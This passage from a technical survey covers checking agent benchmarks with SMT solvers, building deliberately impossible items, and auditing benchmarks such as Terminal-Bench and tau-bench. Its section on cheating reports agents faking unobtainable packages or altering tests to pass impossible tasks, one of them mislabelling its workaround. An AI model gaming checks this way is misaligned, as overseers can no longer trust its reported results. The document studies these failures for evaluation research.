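This excludes the trace that Z3 found, and *MANTRA* treats the disagreement as resolved. However, the formula requires only one pair of calls in the right order, so an agent that assigns a picker, checks the inventory and assigns a picker again would pass, although its first call broke the rule. As written, the forward query should also find this longer trace. Adding after(`assign_warehouse_picker`, `check_inventory`) would exclude it, because every assignment would then need an earlier inventory check.

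The backward query looks for checks that are too strict. It takes each check vⱼ in turn and looks for a trace that the world model permits and only vⱼ rejects:

M ∧ (every check except vⱼ) ∧ ¬vⱼ

If there is such a trace, a language model decides whether to delete vⱼ.

### Repairing a disagreement

When there is a disagreement, either the checks or the world model could be wrong. The four scenarios from one sample share a world model, so the generator examines the world model first. A language model looks at all the conflicting traces together and decides whether they point to a common defect, such as a missing condition. If they do, it proposes one repair for all four scenarios. The generator attributes any remaining conflicts to the checks of the scenario in which they occur.

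The language model can change the formulas only by choosing from a fixed set of typed edits. A program rejects malformed edits, applies the rest, and runs the solver again. After five rounds, unresolved cases go to a person, who sees the scenario, the checks, the conflicting trace and the relevant passages. The program can't overwrite a person's edits without approval.

The result depends heavily on whether the language model correctly identifies which side of a mismatch is wrong. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) measured this in a related procedure in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They had a model translate 227 rules from two Texas legal codes into formulas, then back into English, then into formulas again, and used Z3 to compare the two sets of formulas. When a pair differed, a model judged which translation was wrong. GPT-5.2 picked the first translation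 in 83% of the repair rounds for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When Claude Opus 4.6 made this judgment instead, with GPT-5.2 still translating and repairing, the share of rules that ended with matching formulas rose from 83% to 91% for traffic rules and from 79% to 95% for wildlife rules.

Repairs also make agreement less informative. Two independently written versions that agree from the start are probably both right, but if a language model has adjusted one to fit the other, it may have weakened a correct rule to remove the conflict.

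Some repairs add vacuous checks. In a published case about a patient with hypothermia, two of the five checks forbid calls with a blank patient ID, which hardly any agent would make. The world model rules out blank IDs, so the forward query would have found a trace with one, and the ban removes that conflict.

### Contradictory checks can pass

If the checks contradict one another, no trace satisfies V, so the forward query has no solution and the item passes that stage as a sound item would. The contradiction also hides any other fault the forward query might have found.

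The backward query catches some of these items because leaving out one check can resolve the contradiction. The table shows three sets of checks for the monitor item, assuming the world model permits the calls they require.

| Checks | Forward query | Backward query |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a picker; never assign a picker | No conflict | Flags both checks |
| The same two, and: set delivery options; never set delivery options | No conflict | Flags nothing |
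| Assign a picker for one unit; never assign a picker; never assign a picker for one unit | No conflict | Flags only the required call |

If an item contains two separate contradictions, leaving out any one check still leaves at least one of them, so every backward query is unsatisfiable and the impossible item passes both stages. More generally, when no permitted trace passes all the checks, the backward query flags a check only if that check belongs to every minimal conflicting set.

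In the last row, the required call is the only check that belongs to both conflicts. If the language model repairs the item by deleting this check, only prohibitions remain. The item is no longer impossible, but an agent can pass it by doing nothing.

The language model may miss a contradiction even when the backward query flags it, because the query also flags many good requirements and the flags look much the same. It flags these because the world model describes which calls the manual permits, not which it requires, and so always permits an empty trace. For example, one published airline case is a question about which payment methods a customer has saved, and its only check is that the agent looks up the customer. An empty trace fails this check without breaking any rule of the world model, so the query must flag the check. The case can have passed only because the language model kept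 the check despite the flag.

A direct test for contradictions needs only one more query per item:

M ∧ v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₖ

This query checks whether any trace of up to 16 calls passes every check and obeys the world model. If none does, the item is contradictory or needs more than 16 calls. If the solver finds one, the builder can run it with the real tools. A trace that works there is a witness run. *MANTRA*'s technical appendix describes the encoding and the other queries in detail but does not include this one. *MANTRA* suggests it only as a future improvement, to find calls that the real tools would reject.

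The test would also help interpret the benchmark's results. In each domain, Gemma4, a small model, failed between 32% and 53% of the cases on all five attempts. Without a known solution for each case, it is unclear how many of those cases can be passed.

### Other faults that both queries miss

The forward query assumes that the agent never misuses a tool the checks don't mention, because M_other has to hold. If the monitor item's checks never mention `create_purchase_order`, an agent could assign a picker, also place a needless order, and still pass. The solver would not consider this trace, since the world model forbids ordering an item that is in stock. The backward query looks only for checks that are too strict, so it would not reveal the missing ban either.

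Duplicate checks cause a different problem. To limit a tool to one call, the generator typically writes two equivalent checks, one that forbids calling the tool before another call to it and one that forbids calling it after. When the backward query leaves out one check, the other still enforces the limit, so the query flags neither. This is probably why the researchers had to remove some unjustified limits by hand, such as a rule that a doctor may run a mineral test only once.

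### How many cases survived

The researchers generated 703 cases. The forward stage left 373, the backward stage left 297, and 285 remained after the researchers had inspected them.

The published counts by domain can't all be right, because they show 57 airline cases passing the backward stage when only 49 had passed the forward stage. One tested model passed 27.3% of the airline cases on all five attempts, which is 12 out of 44 but not a whole number out of 57. Similar calculations for the other domains suggest that the last two columns list the domains in a different order from the rest of the table. The version below corrects the order, so no domain's count rises from one stage to the next, and the totals are unchanged.

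| Domain | Generated | Passed forward | Passed backward | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin safety | 164 | 71 | 65 | 63 | 38% |
| Company operations | 166 | 82 | 53 | 47 | 28% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (the doctor's guide to a video game) | 162 | 76 | 43 | 43 | 27% |
| Airline | 80 | 49 | 47 | 44 | 55% |
| Retail | 75 | 59 | 57 | 57 | 76% |
| Telecom | 56 | 36 | 32 | 31 | 55% |
| **Total** | **703** | **373** | **297** | **285** | **41%** |

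In many of the 418 discarded cases, the checks may have been sound and the world model wrong. The researchers did not review the unresolved conflicts, but they note that more rounds of repair or human review would have saved some of the cases.

The method also needs a capable language model. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 8B could not reliably write valid formulas. In one run with Qwen3.6 36B, only 11 of 48 cases passed within 13 rounds, whereas with GPT-5.4 about half passed within five rounds.

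### Faults that people found

Inspection of the validated cases revealed several kinds of fault that had passed both queries:

- **Wrong format:** some checks required a flight from "New York", but the booking tool expects airport codes such as JFK.
- **Exact text:** a check for a delivery address ending in "UK" rejected "United Kingdom".
- **Missing passage:** one check required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, though another part of the manual listed several other suitable foods.
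- **Trivial content:** some scenarios came from an introductory paragraph and contained no meaningful task.
- **Inexpressible rule:** flight crew must not tell passengers about a bomb threat, but a check can only ban all announcements or one exact wording.

The solver can't detect these faults because they don't make the formulas disagree. Z3 treats "New York" and "JFK" as equally valid strings. The missing list of foods is more worrying because the checks and the world model come from the same sample of the manual, so a passage left out of the sample is missing from both.

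The researchers report finding no case in which the language model made the same error in the checks and the world model. One of their published examples casts doubt on this. In it, a patient has a faint glow, which the quoted manual lists as a sign of radiation poisoning, to be treated with anti-radiation medication. The checks instead require the agent to give a medicine called "bed_rest", so an agent that follows the manual fails. A world model with the right treatment would have ruled out that call, and the forward query would have exposed the conflict. Unless the example contains a misprint, the world model either contained the same error or did not restrict the choice of medicine.

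In another published case, the checks and the world model may share an omission. An employee asks for a laptop, which the starting data list as in stock. The checks require the agent to assign a picker, but neither they nor the world model require it to check the inventory first. An agent that guesses that the laptop is in stock therefore passes.

Scores depend heavily on whether a check requires a look-up. Agents failed 10,895 checks, 76% of them because they skipped a required call, often a look-up, and only 2% because they made calls in the wrong order. The solver is good at finding ordering errors but is little help in judging whether a call should be required.

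### Agreement is not accuracy

*MANTRA* acknowledges that its method does not prove that the checks are faithful to the manual. Agreement between two formal versions is good evidence only if their errors are independent, and here the same language model wrote both. Using a different model for each would help, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one question set, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

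Amrollahi and colleagues give an example of an error their comparison can't detect. If the first translation drops one of a rule's conditions, the English version made from it lacks the condition too, and so does the second formula, so the two formulas match even though both are wrong. To estimate how often meaning changed, they had a separate language model compare the original rules with the English back-translations. It found a marked change in meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 29% of those whose formulas did not. That model is unreliable on legal text, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

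Comparing repeated translations reduces random errors. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes a commercial system that translates a statement into formulas several times, compares the results, and checks the statement against a formalised policy. The system achieved over 99% soundness, meaning it very rarely accepted an invalid statement. But comparing translations of the statement won't reveal errors in the translation of the policy.

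The solver also misses conflicts that need a trace longer than the limit of 16 calls. The researchers chose this limit because most of their cases need only a few calls and the solver slows down sharply on longer traces, especially when it has to prove that no conflict exists.

### Using a solver to judge responses

NSVIF, the system that Su and colleagues tested on 820 texts, also uses Z3, but to check a finished response rather than the instruction. A language model writes a formula that connects the instruction's constraints with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Generated code or an LLM judge decides whether the response meets each constraint, and Z3 combines the verdicts.

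By the time Z3 runs, every constraint is already marked true or false, so the solver only has to evaluate the formula. With GPT-4.1, most of NSVIF's remaining errors came from the language model. In all 23 cases where NSVIF accepted a faulty text, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checking code. Of NSVIF's 18 wrong rejections, 12 were misjudgements of tone or topic. The method also uses about 160 times as many input tokens as a plain LLM judge.

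NSVIF can't tell whether an instruction is satisfiable. Take the earlier example of at most 100 words, five paragraphs and at least 30 words per paragraph. If the formula is simply A ∧ B ∧ C, Z3 can make all three letters true, because nothing connects them. To find the contradiction, the formula has to describe the text itself. With w for the number of words and p for the number of paragraphs:

w ≤ 100 ∧ p = 5 ∧ w ≥ 30p

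Z3 can now prove that no solution exists.

Su and colleagues recognise that an unsatisfiable instruction could make a system retry forever. But repeated failure would not show that an instruction is unsatisfiable. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 had to correct its responses to nine instructions. It corrected all nine in fewer than five rounds when NSVIF explained each violation, but when it was told only that the response had failed, it still had not satisfied three of the instructions after 15 attempts.

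### Rules that resist formalisation

Constraints on tone and topic are hard to encode for a solver, because no formula defines a cheerful text. A benchmark builder can leave these constraints to an LLM judge and use the solver for the rest, but the solver then can't detect conflicts that involve tone or topic.

Precise rules can be difficult too. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that none of their repair methods could fix for at least one combination of legal code and model. They identified four recurring causes:

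- The formal vocabulary had no term for something in the rule, and the two translations chose different substitutes.
- The rule combined several conditions with "and" and "or", which the translations grouped differently.
- An exception that suspended a duty came back as a duty of its own.
- A numerical limit depended on another quantity, and the translation dropped the dependency.

Rules that refer to other rules are also a problem, because the procedure translates each rule in isolation. All of these features are common in company policies, so a person should read the formulas for such rules even when the solver finds no conflict.

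*LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) compared checkers that language models wrote in Python with ones they wrote as SMT formulas. It found Python highly suitable, while the quality of the SMT checkers depended more on the model's ability. But only the SMT checkers allowed a solver to prove that a checker was equivalent to a correct one. A builder might use Python to score responses and SMT formulas to look for contradictions, but would then have to keep the two consistent.

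### The flight item as formulas

In the original flight item, constraint (a) becomes precedes(`ask_user`, `book_flight`) on the strict reading, and (b) becomes no_call(`ask_user`). The forward query would miss this contradiction. The backward query would flag both constraints if the world model has no rule about asking and nothing else in the item is contradictory.

The voucher payment in (c) should fail before the solver runs, because a program compares every check with the tool descriptions and `book_flight` has no payment argument. For (d), the builder can use the solver to check whether any trace in the world model leads to a cancelled flight. No trace does, so the rule is vacuous.

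Constraint (e) allows at most two searches, which the checks can't express. They can limit a tool to one call, but they can't count calls as the world model does, so they can't allow two identical calls and forbid a third. Without a limit in the checks, the forward query finds a trace with three searches. If the repair adds the usual pair of checks for a single call, the forward conflict disappears, and the backward query flags neither check because each enforces the other's limit. An agent that searches twice then fails despite obeying the wording, which was the original fault in (e). To fix this, the builder would have to add a counting check to the language.

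## Verifying items that are meant to be impossible

With the checks described so far, benchmark builders would remove every contradiction as a defect. This arguably makes a benchmark less realistic, because people and organisations do give contradictory orders in the work it is supposed to represent.

### Contradictory orders in real use

Coding agents provide good evidence for this objection. Most of them read a file of standing instructions, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined these files in 100 popular open-source projects for six common mistakes, including instructions that contradict each other. Files with such contradictions were more likely to be overloaded with rules. *Arbiter* (2026) lists 21 hand-labelled patterns of interference between instructions in the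 vendors' own system prompts for three major coding agents.

An instruction can also contradict the work it applies to. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents on projects whose instruction files disagreed with the existing code. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. With one sentence added, 91% of the agents' choices matched the existing code, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

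Conflicts arise in practice, and how an agent handles them matters. An ordinary all-or-nothing score does not measure this, because an agent gets zero whether it reports the conflict or ignores it. Deliberately impossible items therefore belong in a separate, labelled test with its own definition of success.

| Purpose of the test | A response succeeds if | The builder must also |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | It states that the requirements conflict and names them | Include solvable items, to count false alarms |
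| Asking | It asks which requirement applies before acting | Give the agent a way to ask |
| Following a priority | It obeys the instructions with the higher stated rank | Show that the winning instructions are compatible |

*ConInstruct* combines the first two, since it sorts responses by whether they acknowledge a conflict and whether they ask for clarification.

### The reversed burden of proof

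In an ordinary test, one success proves that an item is possible. In a test of impossible items, one success proves that the item is faulty, and no number of failures proves that it is sound. Let K be the set of constraints that the builder has made to conflict. The builder has to show that:

1. No response meets everything: R ∩ S(q) ∩ (the sets S(c) for all c in K) is empty.
2. Each constraint in K is reasonable alone, and the conflict disappears if any one of them does.
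3. The conflict touches nothing else in the item.

The first claim needs an argument about all possible responses, such as a count or a solver's proof. Witness runs can establish most of the rest. The builder removes one member of K, solves the whole remaining item, then restores that member and repeats this for each of the others. If every run succeeds, K is the only minimal conflicting set in the item, because any other would remain intact after at least one of the removals. The number of runs equals the number of constraints in K. Someone still has to judge whether each constraint is sensible to ask for.

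Each shortened item is a solvable version of the impossible one, so the builder can also use it to measure how often solvable items are wrongly flagged as impossible.

Removing something from a task does not prove that the task is impossible. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, removed a component that the tests needed from three real code repositories. Each time, the agent recovered the component from a public source. Some tasks in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* also stayed feasible after a tool was removed.

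### Conflicts that a model should report

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models follow detailed instructions about short videos. Its main test has 306 satisfiable items, and a separate set, Conflict-100, has 100 impossible ones. In 70 of the impossible items, the minimal conflicting set contains two constraints, and in the other 30 it contains three. Results on Conflict-100 do not count towards the ordinary scores.

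One instance of GPT-5.6 wrote the items and a separate instance reviewed them. The reviewer checked that each smaller subset of the conflicting constraints could be satisfied, and looked for ways around the conflict through other readings of the wording, formatting, or scope. Items that failed were revised or replaced, then reviewed again.

This procedure addresses all three claims, but the same model writes and reviews each item, so it could miss the same way of satisfying the item both times. In one item, the response must mention the visible ingredients, while every substantive noun phrase may refer only to a person or a utensil. "The cook butters the pan" arguably does both, because it mentions butter with a verb. Whether it counts depends on the item's exact wording, so a person should try to satisfy such items before they enter a test.

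The models got no hint that an instruction might be impossible. A response counted as a detection only if it clearly stated that requirements were incompatible; complaining about difficulty was not enough. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, produced 1,000 responses. Only 60 detected the conflict, and 54 named every constraint involved. For 65 of the 100 items, no model detected the conflict.

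To separate these failures from trouble with the videos, Xu, Wu and Chang examined 152 responses that were well formed and consistent with what the video showed. In 94.1% of them, the model attempted the task without recognising the conflict. In 60.5%, it met a convenient subset of the constraints and overlooked or broke the others. In 23 of the 25 cases where a requirement to include something conflicted with a ban, the response followed the requirement.

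The scoring does not count false alarms. A model that called every instruction contradictory and listed all the requirements would get full marks, because the judging prompt does not penalize extra ones. This hardly matters while the detection rate is 6%, but it would matter if developers trained models to report conflicts.

A model may recognise a conflict without mentioning it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised a conflict or at least a tension in 96% of responses. In ordinary tasks under the same roles, 50% of responses mentioned neither, and 7% stated that the roles were incompatible. A test should therefore report separately whether a model recognises a conflict when asked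 and whether it mentions one unasked.

However, these role pairs would not qualify as impossible items, because a response can be fairly helpful and fairly cautious at once. Even when the question was direct, only 33% of responses described the two roles as incompatible.

### Conflicts with a stated priority

If the conflicting instructions are ranked, the agent can succeed by following the prevailing instructions and ignoring the overridden ones. The builder then has to prove that the overridden instructions really conflict with the prevailing ones, and that the prevailing ones are compatible with one another.

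*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with conflicting instructions. Each conflicting instruction has a number, and in the standard version the instruction with the lower number wins. The numbers are random, so a model cannot guess from the content which instruction wins.

In the 427 coding tasks, the model writes a short Python program under 12 style rules, six of which take precedence. Each rule belongs to a group, such as indentation, quotation marks or licence notices, and can conflict only with other rules in that group. For example, the choice between tabs and spaces doesn't affect the licence notice.

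However, two rules can conflict in general without conflicting in a particular task. In a published example, the task is to write a program that computes the nth hexagonal number. One rule requires double quotes for all strings and another requires single quotes, but the calculation needs no strings, so a program can obey both rules by not using any. Only the rules that take priority count towards the score, so no model fails unfairly, but the item does not test that conflict. To prove that an item is impossible, the check has to consider the task as well as the rules.

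For the other 426 tasks, the researchers added conflicts to agent prompts from AgentIF. A language model picked out instructions that a new one could meaningfully oppose, and for each it wrote one to four alternatives meant to be incompatible with the original and with one another. The researchers used another prompt to check whether each new instruction clashed with anything outside its group or made the whole set of instructions nearly impossible to follow. They regenerated each failed instruction once, supplying the reason for the failure, and dropped it if the new version also failed.

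The checking prompt covers the third claim but not the first, that the instructions in a group exclude one another. In one published example, a therapist agent must never share personal experiences. A supposedly conflicting rule requires any experience it shares to be about workplace conflicts and forbids it from mentioning breakups. A reply that offers comfort without sharing anecdotes or mentioning breakups obeys both.

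The check can also miss clashes between groups. In another example, the user only wants a list of class names, but one winning instruction tells a coding agent to leave at least two TODO comments in the code, and another forbids displaying any user code. It is hard to see how a response could fully comply.

A human annotator reviewed 100 of the generated checkers and found 81 faithful to their instructions, 11 unclear and 8 incorrect. Seven of the 19 unclear or incorrect checkers involved conditional instructions. For example, a checker for "always deliver tool calls using XML tags" might fail a response that made no tool calls.

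Zhang, Li and colleagues cite this review as evidence that a score of at least about 80% is attainable. But the review compared checkers with instructions and did not test whether the conflicts were real. An item can also depend on several generated checkers, because these tasks average 2.3 conflict groups and about three quarters of the winners should be generated instructions. If faults are randomly distributed, only about 70% of the tasks in this half have no winner with a doubtful checker. The attainable score may be higher, because a flawed checker still gives the correct result for many responses.

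The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all the tasks, so faulty checkers probably explain only part of the failures. In the coding half, which gives cleaner evidence, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points when the researchers raised the average number of conflicts from zero to almost ten but kept the number of winning rules at six. Conflicts therefore make a task harder even when the priority is explicit.

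### Instructions that set the same property

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) made instructions mutually exclusive in a simpler way. Each instruction in a scenario sets the same property, such as the first tool the agent calls or the capitalisation of field names, to a different value. A program reads a single value from each response, so no response can count as following two instructions.

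The study has 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five instructions. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios and had to argue in writing that no response could satisfy two of the instructions at once. One automatic validator looked for repeated wording, options of unequal length and tasks that favoured one option, and the other enforced the rules for each type of task. The researchers reviewed every batch and tested the format checkers on 1,382 written replies. They also gave the models each instruction alone, which directly tests whether it can be followed.

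Even so, a response can obey more than one instruction when the checker credits only one. One scenario offers a choice between a JSON object and a YAML mapping, but valid JSON is also valid YAML, so a JSON response obeys both instructions. The checker looks for JSON first and records only that. The researchers disclose this case, but some of the tool scenarios have the same weakness. For a report on test coverage, one instruction is "Measure with cov_line" and another is "Measure with cov_branch". An agent that runs both tools obeys both, but the checker records only the first call.

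This does little harm to the study, which measures which instruction a model acts on. It would be a problem in a test of whether agents notice conflicts, because an agent that ran both tools would have no conflict to report.

The study tested 14 open-weight models, most of them with reasoning both on and off. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions in the same message, 72% to 95% followed the first. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. A test should therefore vary the order and placement of conflicting instructions. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one instruction over the other flagged the conflict or hedged.

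### When a pass is evidence of cheating

An agent may also make an impossible task look complete. Matter studied this with agents that install whatever a code repository needs to run its tests. The repositories required a package that the agents could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or altered the tests.

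Agents in two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually created a fake package, and both systems recorded most of the runs as successful. A rule against replacements reduced this in SetupX from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24. Some agents quoted the rule and then broke it. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter then built a simpler agent to compare countermeasures. The table shows how many of 16 runs passed the impossible tests.

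| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule against replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the system message | 3 | 0 |
| The direct rule and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

A similar repository with a legitimate solution served as a control. The agents set it up correctly in all eight runs under every countermeasure and never reported a problem with it, so the countermeasures did not simply make them give up.

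With only the direct rule, Qwen3.5-Plus passed three runs. In the other 13, it worked until it reached the step limit, without cheating or reporting the problem. A test of impossible items should therefore count such runs separately from correct reports. The samples are small and cover only two impossible repositories, so the exact rates may not hold for other tasks.

### Unintended conflicts in ordinary scores

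Ordinary benchmarks can contain the same conflicts, unlabeled. Even after several rounds of automated filtering, Xu, Wu and Chang found accidental conflicts in their satisfiable set, such as a required exact word that was incompatible with the required output language. They removed or repaired these by hand.

The absence of complaints in models' responses is poor evidence that a benchmark has no impossible items. All 100 items in Conflict-100 contain a conflict, but for 65 of them, none of the ten tested models' responses mentioned one.

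The earlier ranking example assumed that each model always follows the same one of two contradictory rules. The rates Laddha and colleagues measured allow a more realistic estimate. If 5% of a benchmark's items contain two contradictory instructions in separate messages, and the checker tests only the first, the scores of two equally able models could differ by up to 2 points.

Fabrication can have a larger effect. The earlier formula for impossible items, (1 − u)p, assumes that every agent fails them. If an agent gets a share f of them past the checker by illegitimate means, then

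reported score = (1 − u)p + uf

A small share of impossible items can put a less able and less honest model ahead. If 10% of the items are impossible (u = 0.1), an honest model that solves 60% of the valid items scores 54%, while a model that solves only 55% of them but fakes 90% of the impossible ones scores 58.5%.

Few models currently report conflicts, so few lose points for doing so. That could change quickly, since adding one sentence made two coding agents report the conflicts they found. An ordinary benchmark with accidental contradictions would then penalise models that had improved at reporting them.

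### The flight item as a deliberate conflict

In the repaired flight item, the agent searches once, asks the user, and books the cheapest flight with a voucher. Restoring (b), which forbids contact with the user, makes the item impossible. If (a) is read strictly, the earlier count of calls to `ask_user` proves that it is impossible.

Two witness runs show that only (a) and (b) conflict. The agent searches, asks and books when (b) is removed, and searches and books when (a) is removed. In both runs it pays with the voucher and searches only once, so neither the voucher constraint nor the search limit is part of the conflict.

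The scoring needs more thought because an agent that notices the conflict should ask which rule applies, but `ask_user` is its only channel to the user, and asking would break (b). The builder could add a tool for reporting problems to the operator and state that using it does not count as contacting the user. Alternatively, the builder could state in the request that (a) takes priority. The correct sequence would then be to search, ask and book, and the checker for (b) would no longer count.

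## Auditing a benchmark already in use

A benchmark already in use comes with a record of many models' runs, which an auditor can use to decide what to examine first. The auditor also has to deal with published scores, which any correction may change. A practical order of work is:

1. Sort the items by the share of models that pass them. Start with the items that every model fails and those that every model passes.
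2. Run the reference solution and an empty solution on these items.
3. Read the traces.
4. Attribute each fault to the agent, the constraint, the scenario, the checker or the infrastructure.
5. Repair the item or remove it.
6. Rescore the old runs.
7. Examine a random sample of the remaining items, because faults also hide among items with mixed results.

If the benchmark reports a constraint-level score, the auditor should also sort the individual constraints. Every agent fails the original flight item, so it would be among the first to examine. But every agent also gets a point automatically for constraint (d), because it applies to a cancellation that never happens, and only the separate results for (d) would show this.

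### Items that every model fails

In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (September 2026), Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues audited the production record of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 3. The record covers 639 tasks and 28,801 runs. Besides ordinary attempts, it includes 1,605 runs of reference solutions, 1,309 empty submissions, and 4,668 runs in which the agent was prompted to pass by any available route.

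No ordinary run passed 125 of the tasks. The researchers asked the following questions about each one and stopped at the first "yes".

| Question | Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did infrastructure cause at least half of the ordinary failures? | Infrastructure failure | 8 |
| Is there firm evidence that a run can pass by defeating the checker? | Passable only by defeating the checker | 4 |
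| Did the reference solution pass every time it ran? | Candidate for real difficulty | 78 |
| None of these | Uncertain | 21 |

The audit covers whole tasks, not only their constraints, so these figures don't show how often generated constraints are at fault. But the same questions apply to any item with a reference solution.

Two of the tasks scored zero for very different reasons. On `iron-codex`, agents failed all 33 runs, typically after producing about 275,000 tokens, although the reference solution passes. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 runs ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

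The evidence for the 78 candidates is fairly thin, since only 25 have two or more reference runs. A single successful run shows that the checker accepted one solution once, but the checker might still reject the same solution the next time, or reject other correct solutions. None of the 21 uncertain tasks has a recorded pass by its reference solution, and most of them probably have no reference run at all. Running those solutions would take little effort and settle many of these cases.

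Some verdicts also depended on judgement. A panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed runs, but its majority verdict matched the human label on only 41 of the 53. At least seven unanimous verdicts therefore contradicted the human label.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues did not recalculate any model's score. If every model had attempted all 639 tasks, removing the 26 with an identified fault would raise each score by the same factor, 639/613. A score of 50% would become 52.1%, and the ranking would not change.

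### Items that every model passes

Submitting an empty solution reveals the most obvious tasks that an agent can pass without doing any work, as the Veritas study of τ²-bench showed. In the original τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent passes. Another 2% of the airline tasks require only that the reply contain specific text from the database, so an agent could pass them by copying the whole database into its reply.

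A task that should be hard is also suspicious if every agent succeeds at it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed this test, and found that the agents could reach the server directly because it was on the same network. Blocking direct access lowered the success rates by 10%.

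Items can also break after release. Of the 46 OSWorld tasks that test agents in the Chrome browser, 13 stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. An auditor should therefore rerun the reference solutions periodically, even for items that passed an earlier audit.

### Reading traces and attributing faults

Reference and empty solutions do not show why a particular agent failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used traces from 13 models to audit the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. The second pattern is suspicious because more capable agents should normally do better.

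They then gave two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the traces of failed runs, the company policy and the expected answers. The judges followed five steps:

1. Confirm that the run failed.
2. If the agent clearly broke a written rule, blame the agent.
3. If the agent ignored a central part of the user's request, blame the agent.
4. Otherwise, look for a fault in the benchmark. The expected answer may conflict with the policy or with the data the tools returned, or the request may have several reasonable readings.
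5. Blame the benchmark only if such a fault is the best explanation for the failure.

The researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so they affected the overall average almost exactly as impossible items do in the formula (1 − u)p, with u = 0.5.

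The corrected figure may be too high, because the procedure starts from failed runs and can't find tasks that a response can pass without doing the work. Some of the tasks that an empty response passes may remain in the corrected set.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their manual results with the judges' verdicts and with a separate manual audit by Amazon.

| Audit | Tasks flagged | Of the 25 faulty tasks, found | Other tasks flagged |
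|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reviewers | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

The judges missed few faults but flagged many tasks that the researchers considered sound. Some of these flags may have been right. Sonnet 4.5 flagged all 24 of Amazon's tasks, and a second human team agreed with four of its nine apparent false alarms. An auditor can use such judges to select tasks for human review, although here people would still have had to review two thirds of the tasks.

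The overlap between the two human teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks both missed. If the teams worked independently and flagged only faulty tasks, the total would be about 25 × 24 / 20 = 30, one more than the 29 that at least one team flagged. Both teams probably found the obvious faults most easily, so the true number could be higher. The Princeton agent leaderboard now offers *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 tasks.

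In conversational benchmarks, the simulated user can also cause a failure. In the retail part of τ-bench, its error rate was 40% and its critical error rate was 12%. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where the user's tools limit what it can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. An auditor who reads only the agent's tool calls would miss these errors, so the trace should include the user's messages.

### Ambiguous rules that several items share

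Sometimes the fault lies in a rule that applies to many items. Cao (2026) looked for such rules in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. Before examining any results, Cao asked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. For failed tasks, Cao then checked whether the agent had relied on a doubtful clause and whether a competent person could have made the same decision.

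Cao found 15 ambiguities in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Five of the airline ambiguities affected seven current tasks. The retail ambiguities did no harm because the tools reject the doubtful actions. The airline tools, however, leave many eligibility decisions to the agent. An auditor with little time could therefore start with the rules that no tool enforces.

One airline clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In two tasks, the expected answer includes a certificate for a customer whose reservation stays the same. GPT-5 usually applied the clause more strictly and refused the certificate. In one run, it changed the flights, then issued the expected $150 certificate. The run failed because the final database contained a flight change that the expected one lacked.

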